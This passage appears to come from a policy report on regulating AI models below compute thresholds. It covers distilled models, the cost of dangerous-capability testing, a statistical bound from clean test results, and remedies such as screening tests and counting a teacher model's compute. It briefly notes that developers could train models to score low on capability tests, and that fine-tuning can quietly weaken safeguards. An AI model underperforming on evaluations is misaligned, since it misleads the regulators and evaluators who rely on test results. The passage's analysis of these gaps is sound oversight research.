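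A distilled model is usually weaker overall than its teacher, so tests of the teacher are informative about the student. They are less informative when the developer trains the student further for a particular job, as Meta did with Glimmer for agent work. They also provide little evidence about tampering if the teacher is closed, as Muse Spark was when Meta assessed it.

The requirement that the larger model be harmless is becoming harder to meet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A result like that provides no reassurance about a smaller model, which may have the same ability.

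Meta inferred ratings for Glimmer only where Muse Spark had received the lowest rating, which fits this logic. As the largest models become more dangerous, developers can clear fewer small models without testing them.

### The cost of testing everything

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, argues that mandatory dangerous-capability tests for every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that predictably pose no risk.

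Many small models clearly do not need a dangerous-capability assessment. Gemma 3n scored about as well as guessing on difficult science questions, and a spam classifier cannot plan an attack. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and it would be unreasonable to test them all.

The argument is weaker for model families, because Paskov and colleagues' 37 open-weight families from 16 months amount to about 28 a year. Costs also depend on the type of test. Ten automated runs on one of AISI's simulated networks cost a few hundred dollars, far less than a study with nearly 800 participants. A rule could exempt small models from large human studies and still require automated tests.

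*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It also argues that if the only requirement is to register a model, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Both points are reasonable, but the British and American institutes have since shown that governments can test open-weight models within weeks.

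The number of models above the thresholds is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators may therefore want to raise the thresholds to keep their workload manageable. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, because the same capability takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies can reach it.

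### Missing baselines, comparisons and warnings

Google, Microsoft and Meta have each argued that a release adds little to existing risk, but Zhang notes that it is often hard to establish shared baselines for such comparisons. Without a published hacking result for Gemma 4, the developer of the next model of that size cannot show whether its model is more dangerous than Gemma 4.

Comparing developers is just as difficult. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may have been safer or more dangerous than gpt-oss, but readers could not tell which from the developers' documents.

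Even developers that publish results may have different attackers in mind. OpenAI imagined an expert with at least a million dollars for computing, while Meta gave pairs of volunteers six hours to write a plan. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker, including skills, money and time, before they test. Readers could then compare two reassuring results, or at least know why they can't.

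The lack of warning is most serious for open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* warns that developers and governments may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have downloaded and misused it. It also notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard evaluations often fail to detect this.

### What a run of clean tests would show

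Compute thresholds also make it hard to learn whether they are set at the right level. Heim and Koessler describe a procedure for providers to show that a model above the EU threshold poses no systemic risk, so regulators can learn that the threshold covers harmless models. They get no comparable evidence about dangerous models below it. Hooker notes that none of the policies includes a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number.

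Regulators could check by testing a random sample of sub-threshold models. Suppose that a share p of these models is dangerous. The chance that n randomly chosen models are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share of dangerous models were above the bound, testing would find none in the sample less than one time in 20. The last column of the table assumes that the test misses half of the dangerous models, which doubles the bound.

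| Models tested, none found dangerous | Upper bound with a perfect test | Upper bound if the test misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

A bound of 95% after one clean test shows how little a few tests can establish by themselves. It does not mean that most small models are likely to be dangerous, because the formula uses only the test results and leaves out other knowledge, such as the fact that many small models can barely write a working program. At a rate of 28 new families a year, even 59 clean results would be consistent with one or two dangerous families a year.

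The calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of selection, that the results are independent, and that "dangerous" has one fixed meaning. A regulator who tested fifty-nine variants of Qwen would learn about Qwen and little else. The formula also assumes a population much larger than the sample. If there were only 37 families, the upper bound after ten clean tests would be eight dangerous families, or 22%, instead of 26%. With so few families, a regulator could test them all. The population must also stay the same, so a regulator could learn little about the models of 2026 from a 2025 sample.

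The models tested so far are far from a random sample. Government institutes choose the strongest candidates, most of them Chinese, and test them mainly for hacking ability. Developers choose which of their own models to test, and may be more willing to publish reassuring results. Testing the strongest models first makes sense if the aim is to find danger early, but conclusions about weaker models must then be inferred from results on larger ones, not drawn from a representative sample.

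Some results have not been reassuring, including AISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2, which is probably below the EU threshold. If "dangerous" includes models like that one, the formula for a sample with no dangerous models no longer applies, because testers have found at least one.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a short screening test for every notable release. Before publishing a new model family, a developer would run a few automated tests of hacking, biology and autonomous work, and report the scores. Models that do very poorly on general benchmarks could skip the screening, which would answer Transformer's complaint about pointless evaluations. Ten runs of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network cost $460. At that price, testing 28 families a year would cost about $13,000 in computation. Specialist staff and maintaining the tests would cost far more.

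Heim and Koessler's doubts about capability tests apply to such a screen. Small changes in a prompt can alter the results, researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and a company could train its model to score low on them. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A low score would therefore be weak evidence that a model is harmless. It would still give later developers a baseline and let outsiders compare models, and a high score would come in time to stop a release.

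A capability trigger would go further and attach legal duties to the results. An early draft of California's vetoed bill, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe, covered any model likely to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could not have escaped that rule by training more efficiently. But the developer would have had to predict the model's performance before training it, and a regulator might have disagreed with the prediction. Transformer calls this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but considers it acceptable in such a fast-moving industry.

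Hooker proposes instead giving extra scrutiny each year to the 5% to 10% of models that score highest on an index combining several measures of risk. This guarantees a predictable workload, and the cutoff adjusts automatically as models improve. But this approach ranks models only against one another. With 28 families a year, the top 10% would be about three, whether 15 of the 28 were dangerous or none were.

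The EU could act without a new law, because the Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold under the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distilling a large model into a small one might therefore not exempt a developer from the heavier duties. But the Commission needs evidence of a model's capabilities, and developers below the threshold don't have to produce any. One of the criteria, the number of registered users, also works badly for models that people run on their own computers. Designation would be more useful if a screening test supplied the evidence before release.

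Counting a teacher model's compute would deal with distillation more directly. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for developers needing up to about ten times less compute when they reuse an existing model. If regulators multiplied the student model's compute by ten, Llama 4 Scout would count as 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Maverick as 2.2 × 10^25, so both would exceed the EU threshold. Phi-4 would rise from 8.2 × 10^23 to 8.2 × 10^24 and remain below it.

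Adding the compute from the teacher's whole training run would be cruder, because even a tiny student of a very large model would cross the threshold. Either method relies on developers to disclose their teachers, and a company that had used a competitor's model without permission would have a strong reason to hide it. New York's legislature tried a version of this rule for distilled models and dropped it.

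None of these adjustments covers the extra computation a model can do when people use it. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, for instance 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor or control AI while people use it and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. Most of that evidence comes from companies that run models as a service, so it is of little help for models that people run on their own computers. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are necessary but not sufficient.

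RAND's proportional approach, as Paskov and colleagues present it, deals more with what an assessment should contain than with what should trigger one. It adds tests for the risks of open weights, such as tampering. The obvious objection is cost. A developer with many small releases, like Mistral, could limit that cost by running a short screen on every model family and the tampering tests only on the few open-weight models that score highest.
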